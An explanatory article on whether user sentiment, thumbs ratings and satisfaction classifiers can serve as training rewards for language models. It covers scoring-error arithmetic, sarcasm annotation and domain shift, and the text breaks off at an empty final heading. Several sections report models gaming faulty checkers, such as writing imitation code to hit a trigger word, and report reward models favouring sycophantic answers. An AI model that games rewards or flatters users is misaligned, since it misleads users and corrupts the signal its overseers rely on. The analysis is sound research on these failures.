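# How reliable are automated sentiment and approval signals as feedback for training language models?

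## What the signals are and how a scoring error reaches the model

Developers of chatbots and other language models want to know whether users are satisfied. Most users never say, so developers infer it from what users type, which buttons they press and what they do afterwards. They use the results to train the next version of a model, or to judge whether the current version is getting better or worse. The inference is often wrong. Some errors only slow training, while others steer the model towards worse responses, and telling them apart takes a little algebra.

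### Signals of approval

An approval signal is anything a user does that developers read as liking or disliking a model's response. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a vote, a heart or a click on the thumbs-up button in Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Implicit feedback is inferred from what users write or do next. Someone who rephrases the same request a third time probably got little from the first two answers, and a programmer who keeps an assistant's edit probably found it usable. A sentiment score is a program's estimate of how positive or negative a piece of text is. For example, "This doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" should score very low.

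These families overlap, because developers often score the sentiment of the user's next message and treat the score as implicit feedback. The Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this score as a candidate signal, alongside thumbs ratings, whether the user continues the conversation and whether they come back the next day.

Sentiment is an attractive signal because a program can score it in any message that follows a response, even when the user doesn't rate the response. In a study of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users pressed a thumb button on only about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations.

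### How programs score sentiment

The cheapest method is a word list. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March 2026, and that developers found in it a pattern-matcher that flags swearing, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". To build a fine-tuned classifier, engineers take a neural network already trained on a lot of text and train it further on examples that people have marked positive or negative, until it can label new ones. More recently, developers have asked a general-purpose language model to judge the text from a description of what to look for. A language model that rates or compares responses is called an LLM judge. A satisfaction classifier is a program that uses any of these methods to predict from a conversation whether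 the user was satisfied.

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, compared the methods on 555 conversations from one week of a live system that books appointments and routes enquiries. Their company's word list raised no false alarms but found only 1% of the frustrated users. People in these conversations used about three words at a time and showed annoyance more often by repeating themselves than by swearing. A fine-tuned sentiment model did better on the user's last message alone than on the whole conversation, where the system's apologies skewed the result. An emotion classifier built on staged dialogues also did poorly, perhaps because the people in them weren't really waiting for an appointment. This kind of difference between the text used to build a classifier and the text it is used on is called domain shift. OpenAI's GPT-4o,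 given a description of frustration but no examples, caught 96% of the frustrated conversations and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest.

Even the human labels were not very reliable. Three in-house experts labeled each conversation, and their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The researchers then settled the disputed cases by hand to give each a single label. They could instead have kept soft labels, which record how the annotators split (two to one, for example) and not only the majority answer.

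### A reward and a monitor

Reinforcement learning assigns each of a model's outputs a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make outputs with higher rewards more probable. To train on user reactions, a developer logs each response together with what the user did, and turns the reaction into a score, perhaps 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. But training also requires scores for many new responses that no user has seen, so the developer trains a reward model on the logged data to predict the score a new response would get. The language model then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the higher-scoring answers. This cycle repeats thousands of times.

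The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies are hard to avoid. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats even the automatic checks used for mathematics and code as proxies, because they usually ignore intermediate steps or test only part of what a program should do. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

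Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard form, in which training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β lets the reward move the model further from the original.

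When the same kind of score is used as a monitor, it doesn't change the model directly. A classifier labels each logged conversation, and a dashboard shows the share labelled frustrated or satisfied. If frustration jumps after a release, the team may roll the release back. The team may also run an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results, and ship whichever version scores better. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leaked code, told Scientific American that he thinks the swearing detector in Claude Code is a health metric of this sort, compared across releases. He noted that pattern-matching costs almost nothing, while running a language model over every prompt would be expensive. With a monitor, people decide how to act on the score, so they have some chance of noticing an error. But a team that ships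 only the versions with good scores is still selecting for the score, though more slowly than by training on it.

### What a score can miss

A score can differ from what the user felt. Someone who types "no" to six appointment slots in a row may be calm, but every method Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tried had trouble with long negotiations like this and tended to flag them.

How a user feels about an answer can also differ from how good the answer is. People may enjoy hearing a mistaken belief confirmed, and then even a perfect measurement of their pleasure rewards the wrong answer. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It became notorious with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

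Users who react differ from users who do not, which produces selection bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs data from Claude, cautions that such ratings may over-represent both notably helpful and notably bad interactions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users react more often. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with their answers, and that 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up while 4% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Each button then gets eight presses, so measured approval is 50% even though 80% of users are satisfied.

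That paper proposes computing approval separately for each topic, then weighting the topics by their share of all conversations instead of by their share of the feedback, as in the raw figure. This works if, within a topic, whether a user reacts doesn't depend on whether the answer was good. That is a strong assumption, because annoyed users are presumably more likely than contented ones to give feedback in every topic. If all 1,000 users in the example had asked about the same topic, re-weighting would leave the 50% unchanged.

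### The arithmetic of a scoring error

Take a response that truly satisfies with probability p. Let a be the scorer's false-positive rate, the chance that it gives a 1 when the user was dissatisfied, and b its false-negative rate, the chance that it gives a 0 when the user was satisfied. Satisfied users contribute p(1 − b) to the average score and dissatisfied users contribute (1 − p)a, so the expected reward is

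p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If errors are random, meaning equally likely whatever the response being scored, the expected scores of two responses with probabilities p₁ and p₂ differ by (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂), because the leading a is the same for both and cancels. As long as a + b is below 1, the better response still has the higher expected score, but by a smaller margin. A smaller margin takes more scores to distinguish from chance. The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of scores, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)². With a and b both at 0.25, the margin is halved and training needs about four times as many scores. At a + b = 1 the scores carry no information, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

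Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use the same formula in a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. The factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index, matters for monitors as well, since it is the fraction of any real change that reaches the dashboard. The frustration study gives enough detail to work it out for several detectors:

| Detector | Frustrated conversations found | Other conversations wrongly flagged | 1 − a − b |
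|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 92% | 89% | 0.03 |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 28% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96% | 17% | 0.79 |

If frustration rose by ten percentage points, the last-message model would show a rise of three points and the word list a rise of 0.1 points. With enough traffic, the smaller rise is still detectable because the word list produces very few false alarms that could obscure it, so Anthropic's choice of method is more reasonable than it looks. These comparisons hold only if a and b stay constant. If a new release apologises more often, for example, a sentiment model that reads whole conversations may register a change in mood even though users feel the same as before.

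Systematic errors favour some kinds of response, user or text over others, so a and b differ between responses and the errors do not cancel when responses are compared. Suppose a plain answer satisfies users with probability p = 0.7, and the scorer's error rates on it are a = 0.05 and b = 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.575. A flattering answer has p = 0.6, but even users it did not help sometimes respond warmly, so a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66, which is higher than the plain answer's even though it satisfies users less often.

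This scorer is decent by ordinary standards. It is right 84.5% of the time on the plain answer and 82% on the flattering one. Any false-positive rate above 8.75% on flattering answers reverses the order if the other numbers are held fixed.

More data cannot correct this, because the averages converge on 0.575 and 0.66 and the developer becomes more confident in the wrong ranking. A stronger penalty for drift reduces the shift toward flattery but does not reverse it. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, then under the ideal solution above it flatters 70% of the time at β = 10 and about 99% of the time at β = 50. With error-free scores, those rates would be 27% and under 1%.

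### Experiments with corrupted rewards

Researchers have tested this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and experimenters can add a known amount of error to correct rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems at the first attempt. Training with error-free rewards raised this to 20.8%, and training with a + b = 0.3 raised it to 18.6%. At a + b = 1 the score barely changed, ending at 13.4%, and at 1.1 it fell to 0.16%. The shift from improvement to decline therefore occurred near a + b = 1, consistent with the formula.

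The formula leaves out the difference between the two kinds of error, though. At a + b = 0.7, training reached 16.0% when every error was a false negative and 14.6% when every error was a false positive, so wrongly approving did more harm than wrongly rejecting. Rad and colleagues also find in their analysis that a drift penalty can prevent total collapse but cannot make a misleading signal useful.

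Random errors had similarly mild effects in most other experiments. In 2025 Ang Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and still got a larger Qwen model to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards, although a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, as Gupta and Joshi recount. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments with code. But its controlled runs draw new errors each time a problem comes up, and the paper acknowledges that they do not model persistent blind spots. A sentiment classifier that mistakes flattery for satisfaction has this kind of blind spot, because it will keep making the same mistake.

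Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo, an open model with 7 billion, to add and subtract long decimals. In some runs, the checker accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones with a fixed probability. In others, it accepted any response containing a particular word. They then tested the models on 500 new questions and scored the answers with an exact checker.

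| Reward during training | Qwen, answers correct | OLMo, answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, half of wrong answers accepted | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, half of right answers rejected | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Any response with "Certainly" accepted | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any response with "python" accepted | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random scoring errors on half of the wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by about three points, while a single trigger word lowered it by 21 points or erased nearly all of it, depending on the word. Responses that contained the trigger had a = 1 and b = 0 in the formula, so they earned full reward whatever their p. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but once nearly every response earned the maximum reward, it had little left to learn from. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote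 imitation code followed by an invented output.

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about sixty short phrases. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the phrase and on whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in bad answers, and to a plateau if they tended to appear in good ones. A warm tone seems more like "Certainly" than "python", since chatbots use it often and it is compatible with a correct answer. This suggests that approval-trained models would plateau at a mediocre level more often than they would collapse, but it is only an analogy from arithmetic.

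The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how the models would end up. Models plateaued when the checker accepted answers within some margin on either side of the correct one. They ended up worse when it accepted errors on only one side, even though that is a strictly smaller set of mistakes. False negatives, even extreme ones, were easier for the models to work around. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen began answering in Chinese, and training was only delayed.

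Random errors can also do harm. OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports accuracy 8–10% lower after training on noisy data. The wrong labels in that study came from a model's own mistakes, so the errors were not random in the sense the formula requires, and the result does not contradict the milder ones.

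Egashira and colleagues tried to correct the errors by alternating the faulty checker with an exact one. Using the exact checker on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. No exact checker exists for user satisfaction, and statistical cleaning is not an obvious substitute. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in simulated control tasks, existing denoising algorithms have difficulty detecting errors tied to features of the behaviour being judged.

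Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models make the scoring error in the flattery example. They took factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the belief had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. These reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the percentage may not hold for thumbs or sentiment scores.

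Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. They derive it mathematically but do not test it in training. It requires a program that can detect such endorsement, and they concede that any practical detector would be noisy and that a model trained against it could exploit its systematic errors.

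## Sarcasm and disagreement between annotators: the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus

Suppose a user writes to a coding assistant, "Great, you deleted the file again." A scorer based on a word list would rate the message as positive because it contains "great", although most people would read it as a complaint. The word "again" suggests a complaint, but most of the evidence is outside the message. The remark is sarcastic if the user had told the assistant to leave the file alone, but it may be sincere thanks if the user had asked it to delete a temporary file after every run. Even a very good scorer cannot distinguish these cases from the message alone.

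Sarcasm mistaken for praise is a false positive, and it rewards the response that annoyed the user. One fix is to detect the sarcasm and reverse the score, which requires a program that can recognise sarcasm and assumes that each message has a correct label. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus is useful for testing this assumption because it records both how sarcastic the writers meant to be and how sarcastic other people thought they were.

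### How the researchers built the corpus

*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) describes two rounds of data collection. In the first, 60 native English speakers read 32 short situations involving an imaginary close friend called Steve and typed what they would say to him. Steve was silly or annoying in half of them. In one situation from the corpus, he gives you a watering can for your birthday even though you own no plants, and a participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

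Participants were not asked to be sarcastic, and they rated how sarcastic each of their replies was, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), only after finishing all of them. Six other people then rated each reply on the same scale. The second round used 40 new situations, 128 writers and four observers per reply. Steve was a colleague in half of these situations. The two rounds produced 7,040 replies, with ratings from 188 writers and 872 observers.

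If ratings of 4 and above count as sarcastic, the writers rated 31% of their own replies as sarcastic, and the observers rated 34% as sarcastic. Jang and Frassinelli give 8–12% as the usual rate, citing earlier work on talk among friends and on online debates. The rate in their corpus is higher partly because they wrote many of the situations to provoke sarcasm.

### Writers and observers

The two totals could be this close even if writers and observers had picked out different replies. A study of Twitter better shows how often the two sides agree on a particular text. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked people to label their own tweets, then asked outside annotators to label the same tweets. *Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Between Close Friends* (Jang, Braun and Frassinelli, 2023) reports that the outsiders in that study missed 30% of the tweets meant sarcastically, and that 45%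 of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. These error rates give an F-score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The F-score combines the share of sarcastic texts that are found with the share of "sarcastic" labels that are right.

Observers also disagree with each other. Their agreement in the corpus was 0.46 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Better instructions might help. In *Yor-Sarc*, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) gave three native speakers of Yorùbá detailed guidelines and practice examples, and all three agreed on 83% of 436 short texts. Even so, one called 31% of the texts sarcastic and another 46%. Guidelines can make readers agree more without necessarily bringing their judgments closer to those of the writer, who has never seen the guidelines.

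Part of the gap between writers and observers comes from guesses about motive. Jang and colleagues analysed the first round, in which both groups also said what they thought the writer was trying to do. Observers gave higher sarcasm ratings when they believed the writer wanted to criticise Steve gently, but this intention made no significant difference to the writers' own ratings. Both groups associated sarcasm most strongly with friendly or funny mockery, and tended to see it as good for the friendship. This is a problem for reversing the score, because a user who teases a chatbot may be enjoying the conversation.

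A program could try to predict either what the writer meant or how readers take it. A developer who wants to know whether a user was satisfied needs the writer's meaning, but hired annotators can supply only a reader's impression. The reader's impression is also easier to predict. Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned three small language models on the corpus and obtained F-scores of 0.69–0.73 with the observers' labels, against 0.65–0.68 with the writers' labels. Even the writers' labels are not a fixed standard, because people who said they were often sarcastic in daily life rated their own replies as slightly less sarcastic.

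Giving these models the situation as well as the reply raised their scores by only 0.01–0.03. Jang and Frassinelli caution that the gain may be small because of how they joined the two texts or how briefly they trained the models, so this result is weak evidence that context doesn't matter.

Domain shift had a much larger effect. Models fine-tuned on posts from online debates scored 0.77–0.80 on other debate posts, but only 0.44–0.53 on the replies to Steve. The sarcasm in the debates was aggressive and full of angry words and swearing, while the sarcasm addressed to Steve was mostly friendly mockery. A sarcasm detector trained on either source could easily fail on messages to a chatbot, which may resemble neither.

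### Soft labels and the 2025 competition

If readers disagree for good reasons, a program can try to predict the disagreement itself. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The competition used the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, an irony dataset called MultiPICo and two datasets on other language tasks. MultiPICo contains 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. About five people judged whether each reply was ironic.

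The competition had two tasks. In the first, a system predicted the soft label of each item, meaning the share of annotators who chose each possible answer. In the second, it predicted which answer a particular annotator gave.

To see how soft labels are scored, suppose four observers rate the message about the deleted file 6, 6, 5 and 1, with the 1 coming from an observer who takes the message as sincere. The soft label is then 0.5 on rating 6, 0.25 on rating 5 and 0.25 on rating 1. One system puts all its probability on 6, the most common rating. Another puts 0.75 on 6 and 0.25 on 2.

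The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. The first system's differences are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the second's are 0.25 at each of four ratings. Both distances are therefore 1, even though the second system's prediction came close to the dissenting observer's rating and the first's did not account for that observer at all.

The Wasserstein distance reflects this difference, because it measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the actual soft label. For the first system, 0.25 has to move one step and another 0.25 has to move five steps, so the distance is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. For the second system, two portions of 0.25 each have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5.

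The organisers therefore used the Wasserstein distance for the six-point sarcasm ratings and the Manhattan distance for the yes-or-no irony labels. For individual annotators, they measured the average gap between predicted and actual sarcasm ratings as a fraction of the scale's range, and the share of irony labels a system got wrong. Lower scores are better on all four measures.

| Task | Random answers | Most frequent answer every time | Winning system |
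|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distribution of ratings | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| Sarcasm, one annotator's rating | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, distribution of labels | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| Irony, one annotator's label | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 |

On sarcasm, the winning system's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for always giving the most frequent rating. The gains on irony were smaller. The system's estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average (half the Manhattan distance, because there are only two labels), compared with 26 points for giving the same answer for every item. On individual irony labels, only the winning system beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin.

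Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the irony labels were hard to predict because they came from so many annotators (506), but the sarcasm ratings came from even more (872). The nine languages in the irony data may be a better explanation, at least for some entries.

Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, first on more than 40 datasets, many of which record how people's answers vary, and then on the competition data. To predict how an annotator would rate a new item, they prompted the model with as many of that annotator's earlier ratings as would fit, about 29 for the sarcasm corpus, followed by the item. The model assigned a probability to each possible rating. To predict the soft label, they combined these predictions across the annotators who had rated the item.

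They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On individual sarcasm ratings, the error rose from 0.156 to 0.185 when the prompt contained only one earlier rating, and to 0.191 when they skipped training on the corpus. Leaving out the annotators' age and gender made no difference. An annotator's earlier ratings are evidently much more useful than their age and gender for predicting how they will rate a new reply.

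The runner-up system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), required no training. It gave GPT-4o ten earlier ratings from each annotator and reached a distance of 0.792 on the sarcasm distributions, a statistical tie with the winner. The team noticed that models often predicted unanimous agreement on items that looked simple but had divided the annotators. In one of these, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and someone else replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic, although it can also be read literally.

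The competition does not show how much soft labels improve on majority labels, because its baselines gave random answers or the same answer for every item, and none predicted each item's majority label. It also did not test whether a system can work out what a writer meant, because the 872 annotators in its sarcasm data were the observers rather than the writers.

### How well language models detect sarcasm

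In 2024, general-purpose language models were still worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller models trained for the task. SarcasmBench compared eleven large language models with eight smaller fine-tuned ones on six datasets, and GPT-4 was clearly the best of the large models (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026). *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, which reports this comparison, also found that the wording of the prompt could matter a great deal. Asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%.

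Newer models have mostly closed this gap on clear cases, even some of the cheap ones. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) tested dozens of models on a set of posts that includes a "hard sarcasm" portion:

| Model | Hard sarcasm found | Cost per 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | $5.10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | $5.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 100% | $1.18 |
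| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.6% | $0.98 |

A developer who chose GPT-5 Nano over Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite would save 20 cents per 50,000 posts but miss nearly all of the sarcasm. These prices weaken the argument that running a language model over every message is too expensive, at least for short messages.

A model that finds nearly all the sarcasm can still be unreliable if it also flags sincere posts. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, found 97% of the sarcastic posts in a test that combined text and images, but about 41% of the posts it flagged were sincere. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't seem to have this problem on the benchmark in the table, since it matched the reference labels on 99.6% of all posts. But agreement this high suggests that the benchmark contains few posts like the one about the silver rupee, which divided readers.

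Small open models still detect sarcasm poorly without training on the task. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested four on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. They took sarcastic headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and ordinary ones from HuffPost, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them into Hinglish. Half of the test headlines were sarcastic, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best prompted model, Llama 3.1 with a few examples, was right 62% of the time. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, reached 84% after training on English headlines and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones.

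The training data mattered more than the model's size. DistilBERT scored 57% when trained without any Hinglish, and 64% when the additional headlines were in English. It scored 54–59% after additional training on tweets labelled for sentiment, so learning to recognise positive and negative language did little to help it detect sarcasm.

The 22-point advantage over Llama probably exaggerates what fine-tuning would achieve on chatbot messages. The labels depend on which outlet published the headline, so DistilBERT could have learned to recognise The Onion's style. A model prompted to detect sarcasm could reasonably classify a satirical headline such as "Bush elected president of Iraq" as not sarcastic. Majumder and Sen also compared DistilBERT only with small open models, none of which they fine-tuned. Their result is a reason to test a detector in users' language, but it does not show that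 small models beat the best large ones.

### What soft labels can and cannot correct

Majority labels can miss a lot of sarcasm. Suppose 100 users send friendly-sounding messages, and two out of five annotators read each message as sarcastic. A majority vote labels all 100 sincere, so measured approval is 100%. Soft labels, which keep the split between annotators, give 60%. If 40 of the users were being sarcastic, the soft labels give the right average and the majority labels overstate approval by 40 points. That error is systematic, so collecting more messages would not reduce it.

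This benefit depends on the annotators' doubts matching the users' intentions. In the Twitter study, almost half of the tweets that outsiders called sarcastic were sincere. Hiring more annotators would show more precisely how readers are split, but it would not correct a misreading that most readers share.

Predicting individual ratings instead of averages might help with users who are habitually deadpan. But the winning system relied on about 29 earlier ratings from each annotator, and every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. A developer taking the same approach with users would need to know what each one meant by a similar number of earlier messages. Collecting even 29 thumbs ratings from one user would take nearly 5,000 turns at the rate seen in Cider Chat.

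Developers have an advantage over people who label isolated tweets because they can read the rest of the conversation. If the log contains an instruction to keep the file, followed by its deletion, an LLM judge has enough context to interpret "Great, you deleted the file again." But the log may not clarify a bare "Great, thanks" after a mediocre answer.

Tone of voice, which typed messages lack, can resolve some of these cases. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, tested a Qwen model that accepts both text and sound on 181 clips from English-language television. When the audio was added to the transcript, the model caught 23 sarcastic lines it had missed and missed two it had caught before. It also wrongly flagged 11 more sincere lines and corrected only one earlier false alarm.

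### How much sarcasm could distort a reward

The damage depends on how often users are sarcastic with chatbots. None of these corpora consists of messages to chatbots, and the 8–12% rate comes from people addressing other people. Users might be sarcastic more often with a chatbot because they aren't worried about hurting its feelings, or less often because no other person is there to appreciate the sarcasm.

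The formula for expected reward still gives a rough idea of how much sarcasm matters. Suppose a share s of dissatisfied users respond with sarcasm, and the scorer rates all of it as praise but makes no other mistakes. A response that satisfies users with probability p has an expected reward of p + (1 − p)s. If s is 10% for every response, the differences between responses shrink by a tenth, and detecting them takes roughly a quarter more scores.

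But sarcasm is unlikely to be spread so evenly. Writers in the corpus were more sarcastic when they found Steve sillier or more annoying, and an assistant that repeats a mistake after being corrected may provoke users similarly. Suppose an ordinary answer satisfies 40% of users and draws sarcasm from 5% of the others. If sarcasm is counted as approval, its expected reward is 0.43. A repeated mistake that satisfies only 20% of users would score higher if at least 29% of the others were sarcastic, which is close to the rate in this corpus, where the task was designed to provoke sarcasm. An answer that satisfies 37% would need sarcasm from only about 10% of the others. At ordinary rates, sarcasm is therefore more likely to reverse the ranking of two similar answers than to make a terrible answer look good.

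## Satisfaction classifiers used on unfamiliar conversations

Domain shift affects satisfaction classifiers as well as sarcasm detectors. A team launching a new product usually has no labelled conversations from that product, so it uses a classifier built for something else. If the satisfaction score then falls, the product may be worse, or the classifier may be misclassifying the new conversations.

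### What can change between conversations

The same words can indicate different levels of satisfaction in different settings. In a review of a kettle, "I want to return it" is a serious complaint. In a chat with the shop's support bot, it is an ordinary request, and the customer may be delighted with how the bot handles it. In the 2000s, researchers found that sentiment classifiers trained on reviews of one type of product made more mistakes on reviews of another. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a novel's plot but a complaint about an oven's heating. Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) found in *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* that classifiers' performance also varied between Australian, Indian and British reviews of places.

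Early satisfaction classifiers for chatbots tried to rely less on wording. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) describes a classifier for conversations with Amazon's Alexa that combined word-list sentiment with behaviour such as repetition and changes of topic. But behaviour is ambiguous too. *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives two customer service chats that both end with the customer asking for a human agent. The customer who had moved smoothly from topic to topic was satisfied, but the one who had been repeating requests was not.

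A classifier's flags can also become more or less reliable when the share of dissatisfied users changes, even if users write the same way as before. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of dissatisfied users and 10% of satisfied ones. If 50 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, it flags 30 of them and 95 satisfied users, so 24% of its flags are right. If 400 are dissatisfied, it flags 240 of them and 60 satisfied users, so 80% of its flags are right. A developer who penalised every flagged response would mostly penalise good responses in the first case and bad ones in the second.

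### Rewriting dialogues to make users unhappy

*CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested how well classifiers perform when more users are dissatisfied. It used MultiWOZ and SGD, two collections of English dialogues in which a system helps with tasks such as booking a hotel. Annotators in an earlier project had rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and only about 6% of the ratings in each collection were below 3. *CAUSE* counted these as dissatisfied and the rest as satisfied.

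To get more dissatisfied examples, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the system's last reply so that the user's satisfaction would flip, leaving the rest of the dialogue unchanged. If the user had asked for a cheap hotel and the system had found one, GPT-4 might write a reply that ignored the budget. Two people then labelled the rewritten dialogues, mixed in with unaltered ones, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, scoring 0.84 for MultiWOZ and 0.86 for SGD, where 1 is perfect agreement.

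GPT-4 worsened replies more reliably than it improved them. In SGD, it succeeded with 86% of the dialogues it was supposed to make unsatisfactory, but with only 14.5% of those it was supposed to make satisfactory. The researchers kept only the rewrites that annotators confirmed, so nearly all the new dialogues were unsatisfactory.

Two of the four models tested were classifiers fine-tuned on the original dialogues. One was BERT, an older language model that developers often fine-tune to label text, and the other was ASAP, which extends BERT to track how satisfaction develops over a conversation. The remaining two, Zephyr and Mistral, are small open language models that received only a description of the two labels and an example of each. All four had to judge the system's reply without access to the user's response, which is harder than scoring a user's complaint.

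On the original MultiWOZ test dialogues, 5% of which showed a dissatisfied user, BERT and ASAP each classified 95% correctly, compared with 74% for Zephyr and 80% for Mistral. When the researchers added the rewritten dialogues, raising the dissatisfied share to 40%, accuracy fell to 60% for BERT and ASAP but rose to 80% for Zephyr and 81% for Mistral. The pattern on SGD was similar.

The published accuracy and recall figures are enough to work out how many MultiWOZ dialogues each classifier flagged:

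| Classifier | Original dissatisfied dialogues found (of 40) | Rewritten dissatisfied dialogues found (of 524) | Original satisfied dialogues wrongly flagged (of 811) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASAP | 19 (48%) | 14 (3%) | 22 (3%) |
| Zephyr | 15 (38%) | 465 (89%) | 198 (24%) |
| Mistral | 12 (30%) | 429 (82%) | 141 (17%) |

BERT labelled every dialogue in the test set as satisfied, so its 95% accuracy was just the share of users who were satisfied. It would have been useless for monitoring because it identified none of the dissatisfied users.

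The other rows are harder to interpret because a change in the share of unhappy users would not, by itself, change the fraction of dissatisfied dialogues that each classifier found. ASAP's fraction fell sharply while those of the prompted models more than doubled, so the rewritten dialogues must differ from the original dissatisfied ones in some other way. One possible explanation is that real failures often build up over several turns, which ASAP can detect, whereas the rewritten dialogues go well until the last reply. GPT-4 may also have written failures that were more obvious than those of the original systems.

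Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that prompted models are more robust than fine-tuned ones, and their results on rewritten dialogues support this. On the original dialogues, however, the prompted models Zephyr and Mistral found slightly fewer of the dissatisfied users than the fine-tuned model ASAP did, and wrongly flagged six to nine times as many satisfied users.

### Rubrics learned from labelled conversations

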